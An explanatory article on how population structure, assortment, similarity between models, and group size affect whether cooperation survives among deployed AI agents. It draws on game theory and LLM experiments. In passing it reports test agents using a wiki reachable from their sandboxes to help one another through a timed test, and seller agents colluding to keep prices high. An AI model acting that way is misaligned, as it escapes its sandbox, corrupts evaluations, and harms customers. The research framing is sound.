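# How population structure affects whether cooperation survives among AI agents

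## What a cooperative norm is and how selection acts on deployed agents

AI agents are systems, mostly built on large language models, that act on somebody's behalf by calling online services, buying and selling, and writing code. As people deploy more of them, agents increasingly deal with one another, and some can benefit from the restraint or help of others. Whether cooperation lasts depends partly on how individual agents behave and partly on population structure, meaning group size, which agents interact, and how often cooperators meet each other. Most of the theory comes from evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed in the 1970s and economists later took up.

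*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many AI assistants, each working for a different user, that share one rate-limited API, a software service that accepts only so many requests in a given time. Each assistant can send requests as fast as possible or hold back. If too many go at full speed, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants do not know who the others are, cannot negotiate, and decide too quickly for their users to approve each request. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar situation in a test, where agents sharing a job queue sent 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted.

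If most of the assistants held back, they would be following a cooperative norm. A cooperative norm is a rule of behaviour that most agents in a population follow, and that benefits others but requires the agent following it to give something up at the time. A defector is an agent that benefits from others' cooperation without giving up anything itself. An agent can defect without ill will, as when an assistant floods the service because its user wanted quick results. Cooperation among agents can also be bad for people. For example, sellers' agents that all keep prices high are cooperating with one another at the customers' expense.

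### Two games

The donation game strips the problem down to two players. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b greater than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates it with two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. With b = 3 and c = 1, the first player's payoffs are:

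| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| **Defect** | b = 3 | 0 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But two cooperators get 2 each, while two defectors get 0. Game theorists call any game with this ordering of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma.

The public goods game extends the idea to a group of n. Each member either pays 1 into a common pot or keeps it. The pot is multiplied by a factor m and shared equally among all members, whether or not they paid. In a group of four with m = 2, everyone gains 1 if all contribute. If one member keeps its money while the other three pay, the free-rider gains 1.5 and each contributor gains 0.5. A contributor gets back only m/n of its own payment, here a half, so the game is a dilemma whenever m is greater than 1 but smaller than n.

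### Why defectors take over a well-mixed population

Suppose the population is well-mixed, meaning every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Suppose also that each agent either always cooperates or always defects, and let x be the share of cooperators.

Any agent meets a cooperator with probability x and receives b when it does, so a defector earns bx on average. A cooperator earns bx − c, because it receives the same help but also gives up c. When 90% of agents cooperate, a defector earns 2.7 and a cooperator 1.7; when 10% do, they earn 0.3 and −0.7. The gap is c whatever the share of cooperators. In the public goods game the gap is 1 − m/n, which also does not depend on the number of contributors in the group.

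The rest follows if better-paid behaviour spreads. The standard description for a very large population is the replicator equation, which Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, set out. In words, a behaviour's share grows when its payoff lies above the population average and shrinks when it lies below, at a rate proportional to the difference. With two types and payoffs π_C and π_D, that becomes

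dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D)

and for the donation game

dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x).

The right-hand side is negative for every mixture of cooperators and defectors, so cooperators decline until none remain. With c = 1, a population that starts at 99% cooperators reaches 50% after about 4.6 units of time and 1% after about 9.2. Although each agent that switches to defection raises its own payoff, the average payoff, (b − c)x, falls from nearly 2 to nearly 0, and every agent ends up worse off.

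The benefit b cancels out of the equation because cooperators and defectors receive it equally often. Cooperation would therefore disappear just as fast if it were ten times as valuable. Population structure can change this if it makes cooperators meet other cooperators more often than defectors do, because b then no longer cancels.

Real populations are finite, and copying is haphazard. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, model this with the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics. Draw two agents at random, a focal agent with payoff π_f and a role model with payoff π_r. The focal agent adopts the role model's behaviour with probability

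p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_r − π_f))).

The number β sets how strongly payoffs affect switching. At β = 0, an agent comparing itself with another switches half the time, whatever their payoffs. At β = 1, if defectors earn 1 more than cooperators, a cooperator comparing itself with a defector switches 73% of the time, and a defector comparing itself with a cooperator switches 27% of the time. As β grows very large, the agent always chooses the better-paid behaviour. Small β is called weak selection. Most of the exact results in this field hold in this case, and in a large population the rule then reduces to the replicator equation.

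Cooperators can take over a small population by chance, but only when payoffs have little influence. With ten cooperators among twenty agents and the payoffs in the table averaged over partners, Traulsen and colleagues' formula gives the cooperators a 47% chance of taking over at β = 0.01, compared with 50% if payoffs had no influence. At β = 1, the chance is about one in 100,000.

### What reproduction means for software

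The argument requires only selection, meaning any process that makes behaviour with higher payoffs more common. AI agents do not breed, but Traulsen and Hauert point out that selection can work through imitation as well as through birth and death. For deployed agents, this copying can happen in several places.

Users can select among agents by copying each other, as when someone hears that a colleague's assistant gets better results and switches to the same model and instructions. In a simulation of 512 users, Willis and colleagues assume that people can tell one another which model they use, what general attitude they asked it to take and roughly how satisfied they are. The assistant's exact strategy stays hidden, often even from its owner.

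Prompts can also pass from one agent to the next. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They used twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives). In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered one arithmetic question. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%, averaged over ten runs. A second market charged agents for each token (a fragment of a word) they wrote and had no penalty for mistakes. Token use in that market fell by about half, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

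No agent in the experiment knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none of them can have planned the result. The rewording does not explain it either, because accuracy rose instead, from 38% to 67%, in a control that replaced agents at random, though that rise was not statistically significant. The experiment contains no social dilemma, but it shows that selection can remove a trait nobody had priced, in this case accuracy, because the trait happens to take tokens. Restraint towards other agents might also take tokens or time. If so, a market that charges for those could erode it without anyone rewarding exploitation, though this is an extrapolation from the experiment.

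Strategies can also spread through advice. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), which Pilgrim and colleagues summarise, the higher-earning half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. The experiment had no comparison group in which selection was turned off, so some of the change may come from how the models rewrite strategies.

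Developers have the most influence over selection, since they can retrain a model on whatever earned reward or replace it with another. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats people's choice among algorithms as a separate evolutionary process. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) raises a concern that applies to all these routes of selection, which is that deployed agents might drift towards exploitation, whatever objectives they started with, if deceptive strategies keep beating cooperative ones.

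### Copying others and adjusting one's own play

An agent can also change its behaviour in the middle of a task. For example, an assistant might notice that the service is slow, reason about the cause, and send fewer requests. This happens without any set-up spreading from one user to another, and the change need not last beyond the conversation.

Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) work out the consequences of this difference mathematically in *The Cooperation Ceiling*. They call an update rule extrinsic when players look at what others earn and copy, as under the Fermi rule. They call it intrinsic when a player compares its payoff with what its own alternatives would bring, or with a level it aspires to. Suppose four players play the public goods game with m = 6. A contributor now gets back 1.5 for every 1 it contributes, so contributing is profitable in itself. If two players contribute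 1 each, they net 2 and the defectors net 3. A defector that considers its own alternatives switches, because it would net 3.5 by contributing. But if it compares itself with the others, it sees contributors earning less than it does and keeps defecting.

Foster and colleagues prove that this is general. Suppose every defector earns more than every cooperator in any mixed population, and agents occasionally switch at random without favouring either behaviour. Then extrinsic copying in a well-mixed population, whether by the Fermi rule or the closely related Moran process, cannot keep the long-run average share of cooperators above one half. Random switching alone would produce a share of one half, and payoffs can only lower it. Intrinsic rules can exceed this ceiling, but they do not remove the ordinary dilemma. With m = 2 in the same group, a defector would earn less by cooperating, so it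 goes on defecting.

Traulsen and Hauert also note that pure imitation never brings back a behaviour that has died out, whereas an agent choosing its best reply can adopt one that nobody around it uses. Language models plainly can adopt such a behaviour.

Population structure can act through two networks, which need not be the same. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, distinguish the network of who plays with whom from the network of who can replace whom. For deployed agents, the interaction network might consist of assistants sharing a service, while the copying network consists of users who talk to one another about their set-ups. A correct theorem about copying on a network can have little bearing on agents that work out their own replies.

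### Dilemmas and conventions

Following some norms requires no sacrifice. If two agents must use the same date format to exchange records, neither gains by deviating alone. Such a norm is a convention, and selection acts on it quite differently than on a dilemma.

Suppose agents that both use format A earn 2 each, agents that both use format B earn 1 each, and mismatched agents earn nothing. When a share x of the population uses A, an A-user earns 2x on average and a B-user earns 1 − x. These are equal at x = 1/3. Above that share, A spreads to everyone, and below it B does, even though everyone earns less with B. Selection therefore maintains a convention once enough agents follow it. The donation game has no such threshold, so defection spreads even when 99% of the population cooperates.

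In June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing accidentally produced the best record of conventions among AI agents outside the laboratory. They discovered that a small public wiki accepted edits from inside their sandboxes, and they used it to help one another through a timed test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses where 1,201 of these agents wrote, what they called themselves and how they worded their notes. A typical agent was active for about two hours and kept no memory afterwards, but its pages stayed up for later agents.

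The agents copied the forms they could see, roughly in proportion to how often each appeared. Some pages labelled the fourth round of the test "R4" and others "#4", and a newcomer tended to use whichever form was more common on the page it was viewing. When that page and the recent edits across the wiki favoured opposite forms, newcomers followed the page 72% of the time. As a result, each page was fairly consistent but differed from its neighbours.

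Agents earn no more by writing "R4", and habits like this that spread without a payoff advantage are poor evidence that agents would follow a rule that left them worse off. Posting answers for strangers is closer to a cooperative norm, since it presumably took time from the agent's own test, but the copying models cover only the location, names and wording of the posts.

### Selection among language-model strategies without structure

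In the invasion argument, each agent always did the same thing. Language models can remember a partner and respond to what it did. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* explains that when the same two players meet repeatedly, they can do better by being more cooperative towards cooperators. If a pair plays another round with probability w, two agents that cooperate until the other defects each earn (b − c)/(1 − w) on average over the encounter. A defector facing one of them earns b once and then nothing. Cooperation therefore does better when w exceeds c/b, which is one third for b = 3 and c = 1. In single-shot games, w is zero, and recent models often defect.

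Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested what selection does to such strategies, using a method from earlier work on ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma under each of three prompting styles. "Default" was a direct request, "Prose" disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and "Refine" had the model criticise and rewrite its own first answer. A model from the same provider turned the strategies into code. Every strategy then played every other for 1,000 rounds. In each round, both players earned 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected; if only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned 0.

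The next experiments applied selection to populations of twelve agents with no structure. They used the Moran process, in which one agent at a time is copied, with probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. Each condition had 500 runs, and each run continued until only one attitude remained. If payoffs made no difference, an attitude's chance of taking over the population would equal its starting share.

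| Starting population | Aggressive share at start | Runs ending all-aggressive, across 12 model and prompt combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 33% | 2–27% |
| Balanced, 10% of moves flipped at random | 33% | 14–40% |
| Aggressive majority | 67% | 12–65% |
| Aggressive majority, 10% of moves flipped | 67% | 52–77% |

In the balanced population without errors, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations and neutral strategies in the other two. Aggressive strategies never did, and that is the solid finding. Several of the margins are only a point or two, well within sampling error, but they matter little because under the Default prompt the neutral strategies cooperated almost as much as the cooperative ones.

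The payoffs explain why. Under the Default prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned about 1.1 points a round against cooperative ones, barely more than against each other, because the cooperative strategies stopped cooperating as soon as they met aggression. Cooperative strategies earned 3.0 points a round among themselves. With retaliation over 1,000 rounds, cooperating earned more points than aggression, so the game was no longer a dilemma.

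Under the Prose prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative strategies earned 2.57 with each other and 0.99 against aggressive ones. Its aggressive strategies earned 1.80 against cooperative ones and 1.29 with each other. Leaving neutral agents aside, these payoffs make cooperation a convention, in which cooperative strategies do better than aggressive ones only when cooperators make up more than about 28% of the population. The aggressive-majority population started below that tipping point, with two cooperative agents to eight aggressive ones, and 65% of its runs ended all-aggressive.

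Random errors hurt cooperation because a strategy that retaliates cannot easily tell a slip from an attack. Flipping a tenth of moves raised the share of aggressive endings in all twelve balanced cases. With an aggressive majority as well, three combinations ended all-aggressive more often than the starting share of 67%: Gemini 2.5 Flash at 77% and 73%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70%. (Zúñiga Bolívar's text counts only the first two.)

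Provider is the strongest correlate of the outcome in the study. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments of a different design, and Zúñiga Bolívar reads its results as showing the same pattern of aggressive Gemini and cooperative OpenAI models. The cause is less clear, because each provider's own model wrote the code, so the results don't fully separate coding skill from disposition. The two Google models also sometimes differ more from each other than from their rivals. All the study's results rest on one set of 75 strategies per model and prompt.

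A greater limit on applying this result to deployed agents is that it involves a thousand rounds with one identifiable partner. The assistants on the shared API interact with many others and cannot tell which ones are flooding the service. An assistant that retaliates by sending more requests slows the service for everyone, including the restrained users.

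## How often cooperators meet each other

Cooperation can survive without retaliation if cooperators mostly deal with one another. Assortment, written r, measures this as the difference between a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator and a defector's chance of meeting one. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator meets a cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector does so with probability (1 − r)x. It is as if each agent met its own type in a fraction r of its encounters and a random member of the population in the rest. At r = 0 the population is well-mixed, and at r = 1 cooperators and defectors never meet.

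In the donation game, the average payoffs become

π_C = b[r + (1 − r)x] − c

π_D = b(1 − r)x

and the difference between them is rb − c. Putting that into the replicator equation gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(rb − c),

so cooperation spreads when rb > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is r = 1/3. The payoffs on either side of it, when half the population cooperates, are:

| | Cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator | Defector's chance | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
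|---|---|---|---|---|
| **r = 0.2** | 60% | 40% | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| **r = 0.5** | 75% | 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 |

At r = 0.2, cooperation still disappears, but more slowly. Cooperators fall from 99% of the population to 50% in about 11.5 units of time, compared with 4.6 in a well-mixed population. At r = 0.5, they grow from 1% to 50% in about 9.2 units. The condition rb > c does not depend on x, so even a few cooperators can spread once r is high enough. For the public goods game, the same reasoning gives r > (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). With four players and m = 2, this threshold is also one third.

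### Hamilton's rule and the argument over it

The biologist William Hamilton published the condition rb > c in 1964 to explain when natural selection favours helping relatives. In this condition, known as Hamilton's rule, c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, the probability that a rare gene found in one also appears in the other. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection would favour helping a full sibling but not a half-sibling.

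In *Evolution of Social Behavior*, the economist Theodore Bergstrom (2002) treats Hamilton's rule as a special case of assortment. Suppose each child copies the behaviour of one parent, chosen at random, and parents do not pair up by behaviour. Half the time, two siblings copy the same parent and behave alike. The other half, they copy different parents and their behaviours are independent. So r = 1/2, the same as their relatedness. This result doesn't require genetic inheritance, and Bergstrom notes that the model suits behaviour that children learn by imitation.

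This simple form of the rule requires payoffs to be additive, meaning that help is worth b whatever the recipient does. Suppose that two cooperators who meet each gain an extra 0.5 from working together. The payoff difference is then rb − c + 0.5[r + (1 − r)x], which depends on x, the fraction of agents that cooperate. With b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.2, it is negative when fewer than 75% of agents cooperate and positive when more do. Cooperation can therefore persist once it is common, although under the simple rule it would always die out because rb is less than c. Additivity probably fails for the shared API too, since services tend to slow sharply near their limit, where one assistant's restraint matters most.

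Biologists disagree about how this affects Hamilton's rule. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that the rule holds only under narrow conditions, and more than 130 researchers signed a reply defending the theory built around it. Some defenders keep the rule general by redefining b and c as average effects, estimated by regression across the whole population. In the example with the extra 0.5, b is then 3.12 and c is 0.88 when 10% of agents cooperate, but 3.38 and 0.62 when 90% do. With those values, rb exceeds c exactly when cooperation is spreading. Critics object that this requires recalculating b and c for every state of the population, so the rule describes current selection but doesn't predict future selection. Both positions are mathematically sound, but forecasting the behaviour of deployed agents requires the version with fixed b and c, along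 with its assumptions.

Language models complicate this because they respond to what a partner does. *Pathways to social evolution* (2012) examines how relatedness, responsive behaviour such as reciprocity, and non-additive payoffs are connected, and describes the relation as "still not well understood".

### Where assortment comes from

In nature, assortment often comes from limited movement. Offspring that settle near their parents end up with neighbours that behave like them, and imitation between neighbours has the same effect. Among AI agents, assortment could arise when teams in one company copy each other's set-ups and their agents deal mostly with each other.

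Shared origin produces assortment without any geography. Suppose two interacting agents started from the same prompt. Each agent's user keeps the prompt with probability v and otherwise switches the agent to the behaviour of a random member of the population. Both keep the original with probability v², so r = v². With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation spreads if 70% of users keep the prompt (r = 0.49) but dies out if only half do (r = 0.25).

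Agents can also choose their partners. Bergstrom points out that if everyone could see who was a cooperator, and groups could refuse entry, cooperators would admit only each other. In practice, cooperators have to rely on signals, which can be wrong.

Bergstrom models a population in which everyone carries a partly reliable label. All players prefer partners labelled "cooperator", so they end up paired with others whose label matches their own. Suppose the labels are right 90% of the time, b = 3 and c = 1. When half the population cooperates, r is 0.64, well above the threshold of one third. When 99% cooperate, r falls to 0.07, because most agents labelled "defector" are then mislabelled cooperators, and real defectors meet cooperators nearly all the time. The population settles at about 92% cooperators if it starts with more than about 8%. If it starts with fewer, r is again too low and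 cooperation dies out.

This assumes that defectors cannot change their labels. Suppose every cooperator carries the "cooperator" label and a fraction q of defectors copy it. When half the population cooperates, r = (1 − q)/(1 + q), which falls to one third when half the defectors have the label. Selection increases q because a defector with the label meets cooperators, while one without it meets only other defectors and earns nothing. Once every defector has copied the label, r is zero. A signal therefore keeps its value only if defectors cannot copy it or would get a lower overall payoff by doing so. An agent's statement that it is cooperative does not meet this condition, since any agent can produce the same sentence.

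A visible trait can lead cooperators to meet each other more often than they would by chance, even if the trait itself doesn't affect cooperation. In a model that Nowak and colleagues describe, agents interact only with others that have the same trait, and offspring inherit both their parent's trait and its behaviour, apart from occasional mutations. Agents with the same trait therefore tend to share a recent origin and behave alike. A defector that appears in a group of cooperators also has their trait, so the trait protects cooperation only while new groups of cooperators form faster than defectors take over existing ones.

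### Dropping defectors, and how many partners to have

Agents can judge partners by their past behaviour instead of trusting a label. Kun, Boza and Scheuring (2010), in *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations*, simulated this on networks of 100 individuals. They placed one cooperator among defectors and measured how often cooperation took over, averaging a million runs for each setting. If payoffs made no difference, cooperation would take over in 1% of runs.

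When an individual reviewed its links, it replaced each one with a small probability, 5% in the main simulations. Cooperators replaced links to defectors with a higher probability, up to 95%. Under the simplest rule, the new partner was random. Under a second rule, the new partner also dropped one of its own defecting partners to make room. Under a third, the individual looked for a new partner among the partners of a cooperator it already knew. All three rules helped cooperators when only cooperators avoided defectors. When defectors also avoided other defectors, the random rule hurt cooperation, but the two more selective rules still helped.

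Cooperation did best when individuals had about 14 to 18 partners on average. When individuals have only a few partners, a single defector can break up a group of cooperators. A cooperator with more partners loses little when one of them defects, and it can find a replacement through other cooperators. But having many partners also makes it harder for a group of cooperators to form, and beyond about 18 partners this outweighed the advantage.

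The figure of 14 to 18 depends heavily on how Kun and colleagues set the payoffs. They fixed c at 1 and set b to the average number of partners, or twice that number, so each act of help was worth more in denser networks. The result doesn't imply the same optimum for agents whose help has a fixed value. Kun and colleagues find it suggestive that cooperative animals have similar numbers of associates, but the averages they list range from about 2 for killer whales to 28 for one population of sticklebacks. The more useful finding for AI agents is that leaving a defector helps much more if the next partner isn't random.

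### Agents built on the same model

Many deployed agents run on the same few models. This could affect cooperation in two ways that are easy to confuse. Copies of a model may be more likely to meet each other, and copies that meet may make similar choices.

Making copies of the same model more likely to meet raises r only to the extent that an agent's model predicts whether it cooperates. Suppose a market has equal numbers of agents built on two models. Users write different prompts, so 80% of the agents on one model cooperate and 30% of those on the other do. Even if agents met only others on the same model, r would be only 0.25, because cooperators and defectors would still meet at random within each model. With b = 3 and c = 1, that is too low for cooperation to spread.

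There is good evidence that copies of a model choose alike. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When matching a partner's answer earned a reward, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time and two people 31%. When giving a different answer earned the reward, copies still agreed 27% of the time and people 4%. Choosing alike can therefore do harm where agents need to spread out. For example, assistants on a shared service might all send their requests at the same time because each expects it to be quiet.

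In a prisoner's dilemma, whether copies that choose alike both cooperate or both defect depends on whether an agent treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's. Suppose both would normally defect, and an agent believes that if it decides to cooperate, its partner will do the same with probability s. By cooperating, the agent gives up c and expects to gain sb, so cooperating is better when sb > c. Philosophers call this reasoning evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of an agent's choice. One copy's choice does not cause the other's, so under this theory an agent should defect even against an exact copy.

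The condition sb > c has the same form as the one for assortment, and the two are connected. Bergstrom shows that when players meet in pairs, selection favours the action an agent would choose if it believed that its partner would copy it with probability r and otherwise act like a random member of the population. Bergstrom calls this the semi-Kantian rule. Skyrms, in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, likewise uses Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory to calculate fitness when encounters are correlated. But the mechanisms differ, because assortment works through selection over many encounters and no agent has to know about it. Reasoning from similarity can produce cooperation in a single encounter without selection, but only if the agents know they are similar and reason evidentially.

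### Telling models that their partner is similar

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models reason this way. Nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Both players earned 2 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected; if only one defected, it earned 3 and the other 0. This is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus 1 point for everyone, so cooperating should earn more than defecting above 50% similarity. The researchers told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, that both were trying to maximise their own points, and that both had this information. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and sampled each decision ten times.

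Without the message about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With it, six of the nine models never cooperated at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. These six were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every level, and GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%, where it reasoned that two identical agents would both see that defecting was the better choice.

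Kundu and colleagues ran a sharper test by raising b to 5 and then 10, where the condition sb > c predicts that cooperation will begin at 20% and 10% similarity respectively. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once similarity reached 10–30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10, which leaves b/c unchanged, made no real difference. In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own gain and seldom the total for both players. Similarity appears to have changed how these models calculated their own gain, without making them more generous.

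The effect was weaker in groups. In a three-player public goods game with m = 1.5, the predicted threshold was again 50% similarity, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time and Claude never contributed. Only Gemini contributed at high rates, from 60% similarity upwards. Wording also affected cooperation, and Gemma stopped cooperating when told its partner was 10% different instead of 90% similar.

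Telling agents who their partner is has less consistent effects. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), pairs of different models played 20 rounds of a public goods game. They were told either that they faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they faced themselves. When both were instructed to favour the collective, they contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less out of 10 if told they faced themselves. When both were instructed to be selfish, they contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more, according to the table of results (one sentence in the text contradicts this). After the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name each round, no difference exceeded 1.3 points.

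Similar models may also cooperate more without being told that they are similar. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, measured how similarly 23 open-weight models represent the same texts internally, then had all 276 possible pairs play four games. The fitted trend implies that in a five-round public goods game, pairs with fully similar representations would end with 30–35% more money than pairs with no similarity. Similarity still predicted earnings after the researchers controlled for how much the two players' contributions differed, so choosing the same amounts does not explain the association. The association was strongest in the models' early layers, which may mean that similar models simply understand each other's words better. That could have helped them, because players saw each other's reasoning after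 every round. The other three games mainly reward predicting or accommodating a partner, so only the public goods game provides real evidence here about costly cooperation.

### Whether the similarity is real

The models in Kundu and colleagues' study were poor at judging whether a similarity score was meaningful. When told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls unrelated to either agent, Gemini and Claude cooperated about as readily as when it came from moral dilemmas or decision theory questions. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the score as noise, but still cooperated roughly 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it was 100%.

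Models also overestimated their similarity to others. One test measured similarity as the share of identical answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The models agreed so rarely that they nearly always defected when they learned the score, earning an average of 1.02 points, where 1 means that everyone defects and 2 that everyone cooperates. In another version, each model read its partner's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself. These judgements were much higher than the share of identical answers, so the models cooperated more and earned an average of 1.62.

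A defector could exploit this just as it exploits a label. GPT-5.4 Mini defected regardless of the score, so it would take the full benefit from any partner that trusted a high score. The signal could also harm people. In another of the study's games, two sellers set prices, and cooperating means that both charge the highest price. Gemini behaved much as it did in the prisoner's dilemma.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) analyses a signal that is harder to fake. Each player submits a policy, such as "cooperate if the measured difference between us is below a threshold, and otherwise defect", and the difference is calculated from the two policies. With a suitable measure, a player that switched to always defecting would register as different and lose its partner's cooperation. Self-interest is then enough to sustain cooperation, without either player needing to reason evidentially.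 Such a measure is difficult to produce for deployed agents, because their behaviour depends on prompts, tools and memory that the other side cannot inspect.

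## Group size and competition between groups

Most examples so far have involved two agents. When many agents share a service or a budget, the size of the group affects how much each gains by defecting and how easily cooperators end up in a group together.

### What a contributor gets back

In the public goods game, a member that contributes one unit in a group of n gets back m/n of it, where m is the multiplier applied to contributions. With m = 2, that is 0.5 units in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64. If everyone contributes, each member gains 1 unit in either group. But a member that keeps its unit is better off than if it had contributed, by 0.5 units in the small group and about 0.97 in the large one.

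Assortment can make up for this loss. On average, a contributor has r(n − 1) more contributing partners than a defector has. Each of them is worth m/n to it, and it also recovers m/n of its own payment, so

π_C − π_D = (m/n)[1 + (n − 1)r] − 1.

This is positive under the condition given in the previous section,

r > (n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

With m = 2, the threshold is 0.33 in a group of 4, 0.47 in a group of 16 and 0.49 in a group of 64. It never exceeds 1/m, or 0.5, so increasing group size beyond about 16 barely raises the assortment needed.

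As groups get larger, chance produces less of the needed variation between them. If half the population contributes and groups form at random, about one in 16 groups of 4 consists entirely of contributors, compared with about one in 18 quintillion groups of 64. The share of contributors typically differs from the average by about 25 percentage points in groups of 4, but only by about 6 points in groups of 64.

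Even in small groups, this variation alone is not enough for cooperation to survive, because r is zero in randomly formed groups and defectors still earn more on average. Random grouping can help cooperators only if they respond to what the rest of their group does.

All of this assumes that each contribution produces a fixed amount, which the members divide. Some goods aren't divided. When OpenAI's test agents posted answers on a public wiki, for example, an extra reader took nothing away from the others. Larger groups make cooperation easier for goods like this. Suppose each contribution is worth 0.5 to every member, regardless of group size. A contributor then always gets back half of what it contributed, and the assortment needed for cooperation falls from 0.33 in a group of 4 to 0.016 in a group of 64.

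In *When is bigger better?*, a review of research on helping in animals and people, Powers and Lehmann (2016) argue that the benefits of helping eventually level off in practice. For example, yeast cells cooperate to convert a sugar into one they can use, but doubling the amount of usable sugar speeds up their growth by only about 11%. Other goods need a minimum number of helpers before they produce anything, and then one individual's help can matter most in a group of intermediate size. The shared API from the first section is closer to a good that members divide among themselves, because its capacity is fixed.

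### Reciprocity in larger groups

When two agents meet repeatedly, a cooperator can stop helping a defector without hurting anyone else, but in a public goods game it can only stop contributing, which also hurts the other contributors. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed this problem in 1988 for agents that contribute as long as some minimum number of the others contributed in the previous round.

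Powers and Lehmann explain that if groups form at random, the only stable rule of this kind is the strictest one, which requires all n − 1 others to have contributed. Under a more lenient rule, a group can have more contributors than it needs, and a defector can replace one of them without ending cooperation.

The strict rule pays only when its followers fill an entire group. Suppose a group plays 20 rounds with m = 2, and everyone in the population either follows the strict rule or always defects. In the first round, a follower gives up 1 − m/n compared with defecting. With probability x^(n−1), where x is the share of followers, all its partners follow the rule too, and it earns 1 in each of the remaining 19 rounds. Otherwise, every follower stops after the first round. The rule therefore does better than defection when

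19x^(n−1) > 1 − m/n.

Cooperation wins in groups of 4 once followers make up more than 30% of the population. The threshold rises to 70% in groups of 10 and 95% in groups of 64. Reciprocity again makes the outcome depend on the initial share of followers, but in large groups defection wins from almost any starting point.

Mistakes make cooperation even harder to sustain in large groups, because under the strict rule a single mistake ends it. If each agent accidentally fails to contribute 1% of the time, at least one member does so in 4% of rounds in a group of 4 and in 47% of rounds in a group of 64.

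Citing the 1988 model, Henrich and Boyd (2001) put the practical limit at around ten members, unless relatedness is very high. Later work found the model somewhat too pessimistic. In *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014) point out that it treated a cooperator's partners as independent, whereas relatives tend to cluster. In a group of ten, with cooperators rare and relatedness (r) at 0.1, the chance that all nine of a cooperator's partners also cooperate is one in a billion if partners are independent. With the clustering in the 2014 model, it is about one in 49,000. AI agents would form such clusters if a company deployed a whole team from one prompt.

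Boyd and colleagues found that reciprocity supported only limited cooperation, even with clustering. They studied groups of 10 and 40, using published estimates of relatedness among hunter-gatherers of roughly 0.01 to 0.07. Tolerant strategies, which cooperate if about a quarter of the group does, could spread when rare at the upper end of that range, but most individuals still defected at equilibrium. Strategies that required 80% of the group to cooperate could spread only in groups of 10, with high relatedness and on the order of a hundred rounds.

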